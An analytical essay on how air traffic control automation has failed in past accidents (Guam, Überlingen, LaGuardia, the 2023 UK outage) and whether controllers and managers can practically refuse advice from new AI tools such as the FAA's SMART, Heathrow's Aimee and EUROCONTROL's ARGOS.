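LaGuardia's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, shows controllers the aircraft and vehicles on the airfield and warns of conflicts on the runway. Seven emergency vehicles were travelling close together without transponders, so the system couldn't tell them all apart or follow them reliably. In CNN's *Fire truck in LaGuardia runway collision had no transponder*, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, describes the result as an "inability to create a track of high confidence". Without such a track for the fire truck, ASDE-X didn't predict the collision.

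Requiring a reliable track before alerting is reasonable, but the system lacked one in the conditions where a controller was most likely to need help. The emergency elsewhere on the airport that had brought out the convoy also occupied the only other controller on duty, so the local controller was transmitting on the ground frequency as well as his own. A learned system that uses cameras might recognise a fire truck without a transponder, but its designers would still have to decide how confident it must be before it alerts. It should also show the controller when it detects vehicles that it can't track.

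Investigators have not established whether an alert would have prevented the crash, as AP reported that week in *Fire truck in LaGuardia crash lacked equipment needed to trigger runway warning*. The controller recognised the mistake within about eight seconds without any alert, and one that waited for the truck to start moving might have saved only a few of those seconds. The truck also kept accelerating after the stop call. One firefighter heard the first call but didn't realise it was for them until they were on the runway.

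Red runway entrance lights, an automatic safeguard that warns drivers directly, did work at first. They were on when the controller cleared the truck to cross, and went out about three seconds before the collision, as the truck reached the edge of the runway. So for most of the 20 seconds, the red lights contradicted the controller's spoken clearance, and the firefighters followed the clearance.

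The FAA recommended in May 2025 that airports fit transponders to emergency vehicles. The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says* reports that the airport's operator had made no equipment changes when the preliminary report came out, and that similar investigations usually take about a year. In August, ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the agency wanted to dismiss two controllers who had gone home early on the night of the collision. This is a staffing dispute, and the NTSB has not yet determined the collision's cause.

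### Guam, 1997: an alert the FAA had inhibited

ASDE-X gave no alert because data were missing. The warning system at Guam had good data, but the FAA had programmed it to ignore most of them. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into a hill about three nautical miles short of the runway at night and in rain. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board.

Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning system that covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, but the FAA had turned it off within 54 miles because of nuisance alerts. This left a ring one mile wide, mostly over the sea, that made up less than 4% of the area. The rest had stayed off for more than two years. An FAA evaluation noted the problem in 1995, but nobody corrected it.

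In its final report in 2000, the NTSB used a simulation to show that the alert would have gone off 64 seconds before impact without the inhibition. The 747's own equipment called out a height of 500 feet about 26 seconds before impact, and the first officer called for the crew to abandon the approach with about six seconds left.

The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds would have been enough for a controller to warn the crew and for the crew to climb away. The average delays in the PASS study would take up 20 of those seconds, though they come from conflict alerts and are only a rough guide here. The radar controller would have needed more time to relay the warning because he had already passed the flight to the airport tower. The crew would probably still have had about half a minute to climb, which would have left the controller far better placed than those in Washington or New York.

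The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other crew members' failure to check him. It also criticised the radar controller for not watching the flight after handing it over. The alert is meant to catch this combination of mistakes, but the FAA had inhibited it. The NTSB named that inhibition, and the FAA's poor management of the system, as a contributing factor.

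The inhibition stopped the nuisance alerts, but it suppressed alerts across 96% of the area and so removed nearly all of the protection too. Engineers could instead have adjusted the thresholds only where the nuisance alerts arose. A provider could make the same mistake with an AI tool by raising a confidence threshold until the complaints stopped, without checking which real dangers the tool would then miss. This would be harder to discover afterwards than a 54-mile circle on a map, because the lost protection might depend on a combination of weather, aircraft type and traffic.

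### Überlingen, 2002: a degraded mode the controller didn't fully know about

Late on the evening of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The control centre in Zurich, which was responsible for the airspace, was running its radar system in a fallback mode while technicians worked on it. The visual conflict alert did not work in that mode. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found in its 2004 report that the controller did not know the alert was unavailable.

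The telephone system was also under maintenance, and its backup had failed. The controller was alone because his colleague was resting, a night-shift practice the company had long tolerated. He was moving between two workstations to handle both high-altitude traffic and a late arrival at another airport.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 120 | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, where a controller tries repeatedly to phone Zurich and can't get through |
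| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The Zurich controller notices the conflict and tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert goes off in Zurich, but nobody there hears it |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on a TCAS instruction |

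The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. The controller had given his first instruction seven seconds before the TCAS resolution advisories, and he had no way of knowing about them when he repeated it. He believed he had solved the problem and had turned back to his other workstation.

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft safely apart, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS advisory. It also found two underlying causes. International and company rules on how crews should use TCAS were contradictory, and management let one controller work alone at night.

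The Karlsruhe alert came more than a minute before the Zurich controller noticed the conflict. If he had seen a similar alert and reacted in the average ten seconds, the aircraft would have begun to change altitude about 100 seconds before the collision, long before TCAS would have needed to intervene. If he had known that Zurich's own alert was missing, he could also have compensated, for example by calling his colleague back or scanning the radar more often.

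EUROCONTROL addresses this problem by requiring a status message when conflict alert is unavailable. The message would have to list the lost functions. An engineer can learn a good deal from "Radar in fallback mode", but a busy controller may not work out that it also means "no visual conflict alert". An AI tool can lose functions in less obvious ways. For instance, its predictions might become unreliable only for climbing aircraft because one data feed has stopped. The controller would then need to know that predictions for climbing aircraft are unreliable, and would have little use for the name of the feed.

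### The United Kingdom, 2023: a fallback too slow for the traffic

On the busy public holiday of 28 August 2023, NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, lost its automatic flight plan processing system. Nobody was hurt, and controllers could still see and separate the aircraft in the air. The failure is an example of a provider withdrawing automation safely without being able to replace the capacity that the automation provided.

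NATS explained the fault in a preliminary report that September. The system had received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris with two waypoints, or named navigation points, that shared the code DVL, one in North Dakota and the other in northern France. The software searched for the part of the route that crossed UK airspace, chose the wrong DVL as the exit, and got a route that left the UK before entering it. It could not resolve the contradiction, so it shut down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and shut down too. This all took less than 20 seconds.

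Controllers still had about four hours of flight data in the system. After that, staff would have to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour. NATS therefore restricted the number of flights before the data ran out. The repair took about six hours. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator, found that the engineer on call was at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. NATS did not ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure, by which time the data had run out. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

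Assuming 400 plans arrive in a normal hour, a six-hour repair with a four-hour buffer leaves two hours uncovered, in which 800 plans arrive and staff can enter 120. To process them all, NATS would have needed a buffer two hours longer, a repair two hours faster, or several times as many people entering plans. Traffic limits kept the operation safe but caused flight cancellations.

The software was right to stop when it couldn't process its input, but a better design would have rejected the one bad flight plan, passed it to a person and carried on with the rest. Designers of AI tools must also decide how much to shut down when a single input fails a check. A learned system might not have stopped at all and instead produced a plausible route through the wrong waypoint, which would have been harder to notice than a shutdown.

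### The cases by point of failure

| Point of failure | Case | What the automation did | Time available | A check for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | LaGuardia, 2026 | Could not track the truck, so predicted no conflict | About 20 seconds from clearance to impact | Does the tool show what it can't track? |
| Alert not distinguished | Washington, 2025 | Gave the same alert as for minor conflicts | 26 seconds | Does a critical warning look and sound different? |
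| Alert suppressed | Guam, 1997 | Ignored low aircraft within 54 miles | 64 seconds, had the alert been active | Who reviews inhibitions and thresholds, and how often? |
| Degraded state not known | Überlingen, 2002 | Ran without its visual alert | About two minutes, going by the alert in Karlsruhe | Does the controller know which functions are missing? |
| Fallback too slow | UK, 2023 | Primary and backup shut down on the same flight plan | About four hours | Can the fallback handle the traffic until the repair is finished? |

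Whether there was enough time depended on the slowest step in the response, which differed from case to case. More time therefore did not guarantee a better outcome. Four hours was too short in the UK because the repair took six, while a minute would probably have been enough at Guam. In Washington, the slowest step was recognising that the pilots were looking at the wrong aircraft. In New York, it was getting the truck's crew to understand a radio call, and a better alert in the tower would not have changed that.

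The cases also overlap more than the table shows. In the Washington accident, alerts were suppressed too, because TCAS could not give resolution advisories so close to the ground. At Überlingen, an alert sounded but nobody heard it, and a backup telephone line failed. A provider that fixed only the failure named in the first column would leave other weaknesses in place.

### What case reports cannot show

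Investigators examine the alerts that failed to prevent an accident, but nobody writes a comparable report when an alert prompts a controller to turn an aircraft in time. If one alert system prevented 990 of 1,000 potential accidents and another prevented none of ten, each would leave ten accidents to investigate, and the two sets of reports could look much the same.

The Washington investigation found that between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. None of these roughly 15,000 encounters ended in a collision. In some, a conflict alert may have led a controller to step in. In others, the pilots were watching each other as intended, or the aircraft may have missed each other by luck. The accident report doesn't show how many encounters belong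 in each group, so the alert's success rate can't be calculated from it.

The five cases were chosen to illustrate five kinds of failure, so they don't show which kind is most common. A provider deciding where to spend money would need counts of each kind from its own operation, including near misses and periods when alerts were off.

Hindsight also makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. A reader of the Washington report knows which of the evening's alerts came before a collision, but the controller had already heard several that didn't lead to one. If the tower had alerts at the rate of those last 18 minutes for one hour a day, it would have about 6,000 a year. It is fair to ask why this alert didn't stand out, but the question is mainly about the alert's design.

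Hindsight can also make the warnings that organisations missed look clearer than they were. The FAA had a record of the inhibition at Guam, had data on close encounters near Washington, and had urged airports to fit transponders to their vehicles ten months before the LaGuardia crash. To judge how clear each warning was at the time, an investigator would have to compare it with all the other weaknesses then on file, most of which never contributed to an accident. The NTSB's criticism is strongest where an organisation skipped something it was already required to do. For example, the FAA could not document the annual reviews of the Washington helicopter routes that its own order required.

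Claims about what would have prevented an accident need similar care, because they usually change one thing and hold everything else constant. The 64 seconds at Guam come from replaying one flight with the alert switched on. If the FAA had left the alert on, controllers there would also have received for years the nuisance alerts that led the FAA to inhibit it, and they might have responded more slowly to the alert for that flight.

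## Trials and first deployments of AI tools

All five of those cases involved fixed-rule software, but AI tools are now entering air traffic control. How easily a person can refuse a tool's output depends on whether the tool advises hours ahead, advises minutes ahead or acts on its own.

| System | What the software does | What a person can refuse | Time to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, in US traffic management | Recommends routes and departure times | Any recommendation, at several stages of review | Often hours, less once a flight is airborne |
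| SafeOPS, a European research project | Predicts that an aircraft will break off its landing | The prediction | A minute or two |
| Aimee, at Heathrow | Reports from camera images that a landed aircraft has left the runway | The report | Until the next aircraft needs its landing clearance |
| ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype | Plans clearances and, in its more automated modes, sends them | A proposed clearance, or one already sent | Seconds to minutes |
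| DLR's "digital controller" | Shares the control of traffic with a human | Depends on how the two divide the work | Seconds to minutes |
| Project Bluebird's agents | Control simulated aircraft | An instructor can step in | Seconds to minutes, in simulation only |

### What SMART does

The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a cloud-based planning layer that works alongside existing systems. It forecasts where traffic will exceed the capacity of airports and airspace, and recommends other routes or departure times. It gives the FAA and the airlines a shared view of traffic before flights depart, and updates its forecasts during the day. It uses roughly 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing.

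The software uses predictive machine learning rather than generative AI, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* It is therefore unlikely to fail as a chatbot does, by inventing a plausible sentence. But it can still forecast that a storm will clear an hour earlier than it does, or recommend a route through a sector that is about to fill up.

Officials have given several figures for how far ahead the FAA's SMART software looks. In April 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers* that it could spot a problem 45 days ahead and solve it by moving some flights by five or ten minutes. Flying's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reports that officials hoped for forecasts up to six months ahead and planned to begin with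 en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* describes planning hours, days or weeks ahead.

Some descriptions suggest that the tool's work would be closer to the controller's own. According to The Star's *FAA taps Air Space Intelligence for AI traffic control tool* (2026), it could predict when two flights might converge and suggest route changes. The FAA also writes of "potential conflicts", which can mean either too many flights planned through the same airspace or two aircraft on crossing paths. A planner can resolve the first kind by delaying a departure. Software that gave advice about the second kind a few minutes ahead would be doing part of the controller's job of separating aircraft, and would need much stricter checks.

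The programme moved quickly. AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* credits The Air Current with first revealing it, on 17 April 2026. In June, the FAA's *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence to Deploy State-of-the-Art Air Traffic Control Software* (2026) announced a 12-year contract, worth about $875 million, with the startup Air Space Intelligence. The contract also covers the data system that SMART belongs to, which will become the technical backbone of the FAA's national command centre. Limited operations began on 21 September at the three main Washington-area airports. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART has covered all 22 en-route centres since 10 November. Alaska Airlines and other carriers already used similar software from the supplier, which probably made this pace possible, but an airline's dispatchers plan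 only their own flights.

### The people between SMART and the cockpit

A recommendation passes through several hands before it affects a flight:

1. Specialists at an operations centre near Washington, staffed around the clock, review it.
2. If they support it, they send it to the FAA's command centre, which manages traffic flows across the country.
3. The command centre passes it on to the air traffic facilities concerned.
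4. The facility accepts or rejects it.

Accounts differ on who decides in the last step. WTVF's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* says that controllers receive the recommendations for consideration, while ExecutiveGov says that local facility leaders can accept or reject them. If the leaders decide, the controller at the radar display sees the result when a flight arrives on a different route or at a different time. The controller can still turn that aircraft to keep it away from another, but has no practical way to refuse the plan that brought both into the sector.

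Several reviewers may also catch no more errors than one. Suppose that each of three reviewers would catch half of all bad recommendations. If they judge independently, one bad recommendation in eight gets past all three. If the second and third assume that the first has already checked, half get through. The chain provides more protection if each reviewer checks something different. For example, the specialists could check the forecast while the local facility checks whether its sectors have enough staff.

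### Why hours of planning make refusal easier

Suppose SMART recommends at noon that a flight leaving at two o'clock take a northerly route around a storm. A manager who doubts the advice has up to two hours to look at a second forecast, ask the airline whether the aircraft has enough fuel for the longer route, and call the next centre. The controller in the earlier head-on example had 18 seconds to spare if one aircraft turned.

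Doing nothing is also safe at this stage. If nobody agrees to the new route, the old one stays in force and the aircraft is still at the gate. A wrong refusal might delay passengers by half an hour. If the manager accepts bad advice, the controllers along the route still separate the aircraft, with conflict alert and TCAS as backups. In separation work, however, the aircraft keep converging while the controller thinks, so refusing one clearance helps only if the controller quickly finds another.

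The advantage shrinks when many recommendations arrive at once, as they would in a storm. If SMART produced 300 in an hour and five specialists reviewed them, each recommendation would get one minute of one person's time, however long before departure it came. The recommendations may also depend on each other. Rejecting one reroute may overload a sector that the others were meant to relieve, so the manager would have to rework the plan to avoid this.

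Planning errors are also harder to recognise. A controller can see two aircraft converging on the display, but cannot be sure at noon that a forecast for four o'clock is wrong. SMART updates its recommendations throughout the day, so some may concern flights already airborne. An aircraft flying at 450 knots reaches a storm 150 nautical miles away in 20 minutes, and the reviewers, the local facility, the controller and the crew all have to act within that time.

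### The FAA's results

The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights in the initial Washington test, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. The savings total about 30 hours of flying and 14,400 gallons. The national expansion came 50 days after the launch, so SMART helped reroute an average of fewer than four flights a day.

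These figures concern efficiency, and the FAA does not say how often people refused the advice. If SMART recommended 200 reroutes, the reviewers would have accepted 90% of them, but if it recommended 2,000, they would have accepted only 9%. A high rate might mean that the advice was good or that reviewers approved it too readily, while a low rate might mean that the advice was poor or that reviewers were strict. The savings are estimates, because nobody flew the original routes on the same day for comparison.

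The results also describe SMART when it was working. They don't show what reviewers did when it was wrong, or how planning continued when it was unavailable. Officials told Davis that phased operational testing, employee training and assessments came before the expansion. But they are not known to have published a test that deliberately gave the software a bad forecast and measured how many of the resulting recommendations reached a control centre.

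AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that members of Congress asked in October about an initial 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before the FAA used it more widely. A 90-day evaluation starting at launch would have ended on 20 December, nearly six weeks after the national expansion. Without the standards, outsiders can't tell whether the FAA planned to continue the evaluation during the expansion or decided by November that it had enough evidence.

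### Who was consulted, and who wants an audit

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said in a statement quoted in NPR's report on the launch that it had not been involved in SMART's "design, testing, or implementation" and so could not comment on the system's effect on the workforce. Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National Airport, said officials had told him that individual controllers had not been involved either. In Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, he adds that nobody had trained controllers on the system before the local airports adopted it.

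This doesn't necessarily contradict the officials who say that employees received training. They may mean the specialists and traffic managers who use SMART directly, since a controller separating aircraft doesn't need to operate it. But controllers need to know that traffic flows may change because of a forecast, and whom to call when a new flow doesn't work. Airlines seem to have had more say. Delta's chief executive, for example, said his company was "actively engaged in the development process".

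On 9 October, a group of House Democrats asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency disclosed its safety evaluations, including how the tool would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, their letter said that frontline workers had heard of the launch only days ahead or not at all. Beyer signed the letter even though a conversation with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of his worries.

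Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* gives the fullest account of the request. They want the auditors to examine:

- the FAA's safety risk assessments, and its plans for testing and certifying the software;
- whether it has measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability, and monitors performance continuously;
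- how it consulted and trained staff;
- why it chose to start in congested airspace such as Washington's.

The second item would be the most useful for showing whether people can reject bad advice in time, if the standards include how many wrong recommendations reviewers catch. However, requesting an audit doesn't establish that there is a problem, and according to press reports, the letters mostly ask for evidence and don't describe a dangerous recommendation.

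According to iAfrica, Michael McCormick of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University said that no other country has a working AI tool of this kind, although EUROCONTROL is testing one. If he is right, the FAA can't rely on another provider's safety record and has to produce its own.

### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the national expansion, a communications failure halted departures across the United States for nearly five hours. House Democrats estimated in a letter that the resulting cancellations affected 1.5 million passengers. The supplier and officials at the FAA, the Transportation Department and the Department of Homeland Security said that SMART had nothing to do with the failure.

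Duffy said that a project to replace old copper wiring had overwhelmed the network with data, according to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*. The FAA also says that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This makes a coincidence more likely than a link between SMART and the ground stop, although the FAA, the Transportation Department and the supplier all have a stake in the system.

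On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote to the FAA again, saying they had yet to receive "any substantive information" proving that the agency validated SMART before expanding it (AVweb, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). They gave the FAA until 30 November to provide the validation data and describe the safeguards against an outage. The FAA said it would respond to them directly (CNA, *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*).

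The question about outages matters even if SMART did not contribute to this failure. A cloud-based planner depends on a network, and a network failure could make it unavailable just when managers have thousands of delayed flights to reschedule. Controllers could still separate the aircraft already in the air, but managers would need another way to plan the recovery and enough practice to use it.

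### Whether the human always decides

Duffy promised at the launch that "humans control the airspace, humans make decisions". Every published account of SMART is consistent with that promise as a description of formal authority. Duffy has also called the system essentially "dumb AI". Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, played down fears of the tool acting outside human control, because people will still keep the aircraft apart.

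The objection is that a person with the authority to refuse may lack the time, knowledge or support to do so. The FAA is short thousands of certified controllers, and many of those it has work mandatory overtime. The objection is fairly weak for the specialists near Washington, since reviewing recommendations is their job. It is stronger at a local facility, where a supervisor may have to judge a reroute while covering for absent colleagues. The laboratory findings on complacency suggest that people in that position will check less.

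Training affects whether managers can reject the tool's advice selectively. A manager who knows that SMART's forecasts are poor for a certain kind of summer storm can be more skeptical in those cases, while one who learned of the tool a few days before it arrived can only trust or distrust its advice in general. The lawmakers' November letter also cites reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the speed of the deployment. The reports are unproven, and the FAA declined to comment to CNA, but staff who believed the reports would have a reason to stay silent about bad recommendations.

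The FAA expects SMART to reduce pressure on controllers by preventing surges of traffic. If it does, controllers will have more time to question the outputs they are given, and staffing will become partly an argument for the tool. But the FAA also expects SMART to create capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and new types of aircraft. Suppose an airport can accept 60 arrivals an hour in bad weather with manual planning and 66 with SMART. If airlines schedule 66, switching SMART off for three hours of bad weather would leave 18 flights waiting. Managers could still switch it off, but doing so would delay more flights each year as the schedule filled up.

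Mike O'Donnell, a former FAA official, wants clear ways to verify what the AI produces. For SMART, the FAA could publish how many recommendations each stage of the review rejects, why, and how many accepted ones later prove wrong. These figures would be a better test of whether people are in charge than another assurance that they are.

### Advice a minute or two before landing

A tower controller has much less time. On a busy runway, the controller often lets an aircraft take off between landings. If the pilots of the next arriving aircraft then break off their approach and climb away (a go-around), the controller suddenly has two aircraft climbing close together. The SESAR project SafeOPS investigated whether machine learning could predict go-arounds early enough to help.

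An aircraft four nautical miles from the runway at 140 knots will reach it in about 103 seconds. If the tool predicts a go-around at that point, the controller can keep a departing aircraft on the ground. Ignoring the prediction takes no effort, and the controller then handles any go-around as they would without the tool.

Go-arounds are rare, so many predictions of them will be wrong. Suppose three approaches in 1,000 end in a go-around, and the tool predicts half of these and wrongly flags one in 200 normal approaches. For every 1,000 approaches, it will correctly predict 1.5 go-arounds and wrongly predict about five, so 23% of its go-around predictions will be correct. This error rate could still be acceptable, because each wrong prediction delays one departure by a minute or two. It would be less acceptable if the controller also warned the crew, who might be distracted while landing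 normally.

A go-around that the tool fails to predict is the greater concern, because a controller who has come to expect warnings may release a departure into a tighter gap when no warning appears. Measuring this risk requires a simulation in which controllers use the tool for some time and then face a go-around it failed to predict, since testing the predictor's accuracy on past flights doesn't show how controllers respond to it.

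In 2019, NATS began a trial at Heathrow of Aimee, an AI system from the Canadian company Searidge Technologies. Heathrow's control tower is 87 metres high, and low cloud can hide the runways from the controllers at the top. They then rely on radar to know when a landed aircraft has left the runway, and leave more space between arrivals. NATS said at the time that the extra spacing reduced landing capacity by about 20%. Aimee interprets images from cameras below the cloud and reports when the runway is clear. The controller then decides whether the next aircraft may land.

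The dangerous error is for Aimee to report that the runway is clear when an aircraft is still on it. The controller can reject the report but needs a reason to doubt it, and Aimee is most useful when the controller can't see the runway and has only radar as independent evidence. If the airport uses Aimee to reduce the spacing that controllers add when they have only radar, they will have less time to check its reports against the radar.

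NATS planned to begin outside live operations by studying more than 50,000 arrivals. Such a test can count the software's mistakes without putting anyone at risk, but it doesn't show whether controllers would notice them. Even 50,000 arrivals without a false report would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about one in 16,700. An airport that used the tool for 650 landings a day could still get a false report as often as every 26 days.

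### Software that issues clearances

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls the upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, developed ARGOS, a prototype that plans clearances for aircraft en route. In its more automated modes, ARGOS is meant to send these clearances by data link. A busy controller can refuse a proposed clearance by doing nothing, but if ARGOS has already sent a wrong one, the controller has to notice the mistake and replace the clearance.

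A controller can leave a proposed climb on the screen while dealing with other aircraft. Once the crew is climbing towards an aircraft 1,000 feet above, the controller has only about 30 seconds, as in the case described earlier. Perhaps 15 of those are available for noticing the problem and deciding what to do, because the radio call, the pilot's response and the levelling off take up the rest. Displaying each clearance before the software sends it helps little unless the controller has time to look at every one.

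DLR, the German Aerospace Center, calls its software a "digital controller" and reports 25% higher traffic with it. This figure measures what a human and working software can handle together, but doesn't measure what happens when the software stops. If a sector holds 16 aircraft without the software and 20 with it, a failure would leave the human with four too many. With no new arrivals and one aircraft leaving each minute, as in the earlier handover example, getting back to 16 would take four minutes.

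Those four minutes matter more than the 25% for judging whether the human can override the software. A useful trial would switch the software off without warning at the higher traffic level and record the losses of separation. It would also need a case in which the software keeps running but sends one bad clearance, because the human can at least see from a shutdown that something is wrong.

Controllers watched Project Bluebird's agents in the earlier experiment. The project has also tested AI agents against a regulated assessment for trainee controllers. Such an assessment has two advantages over measuring delays or fuel use. Experienced instructors judge the whole performance, including whether the traffic is orderly, and the agents' developers did not choose the standard, which existed before the agents.

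But the assessment was designed for people. An examiner who sees a trainee handle a crossing conflict well can reasonably assume that the trainee will cope with a slightly different one. Software doesn't always generalise this way. The traffic-light system described earlier did worst on nearly empty roads, which no examiner would have considered a hard case. An agent therefore needs many more exercises than a trainee, including some that look too easy to test.

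Instructor interventions would be the most informative result, because each one marks a point where a controller on duty would have had to override the agent. If an agent completed 20 exercises of 40 minutes without any, the true rate could still be nearly two interventions per eight hours of control, at the 95% confidence level. An instructor in an assessment also watches one candidate closely and expects mistakes, so a well-timed intervention doesn't show that a controller would step in as quickly after months without needing to.
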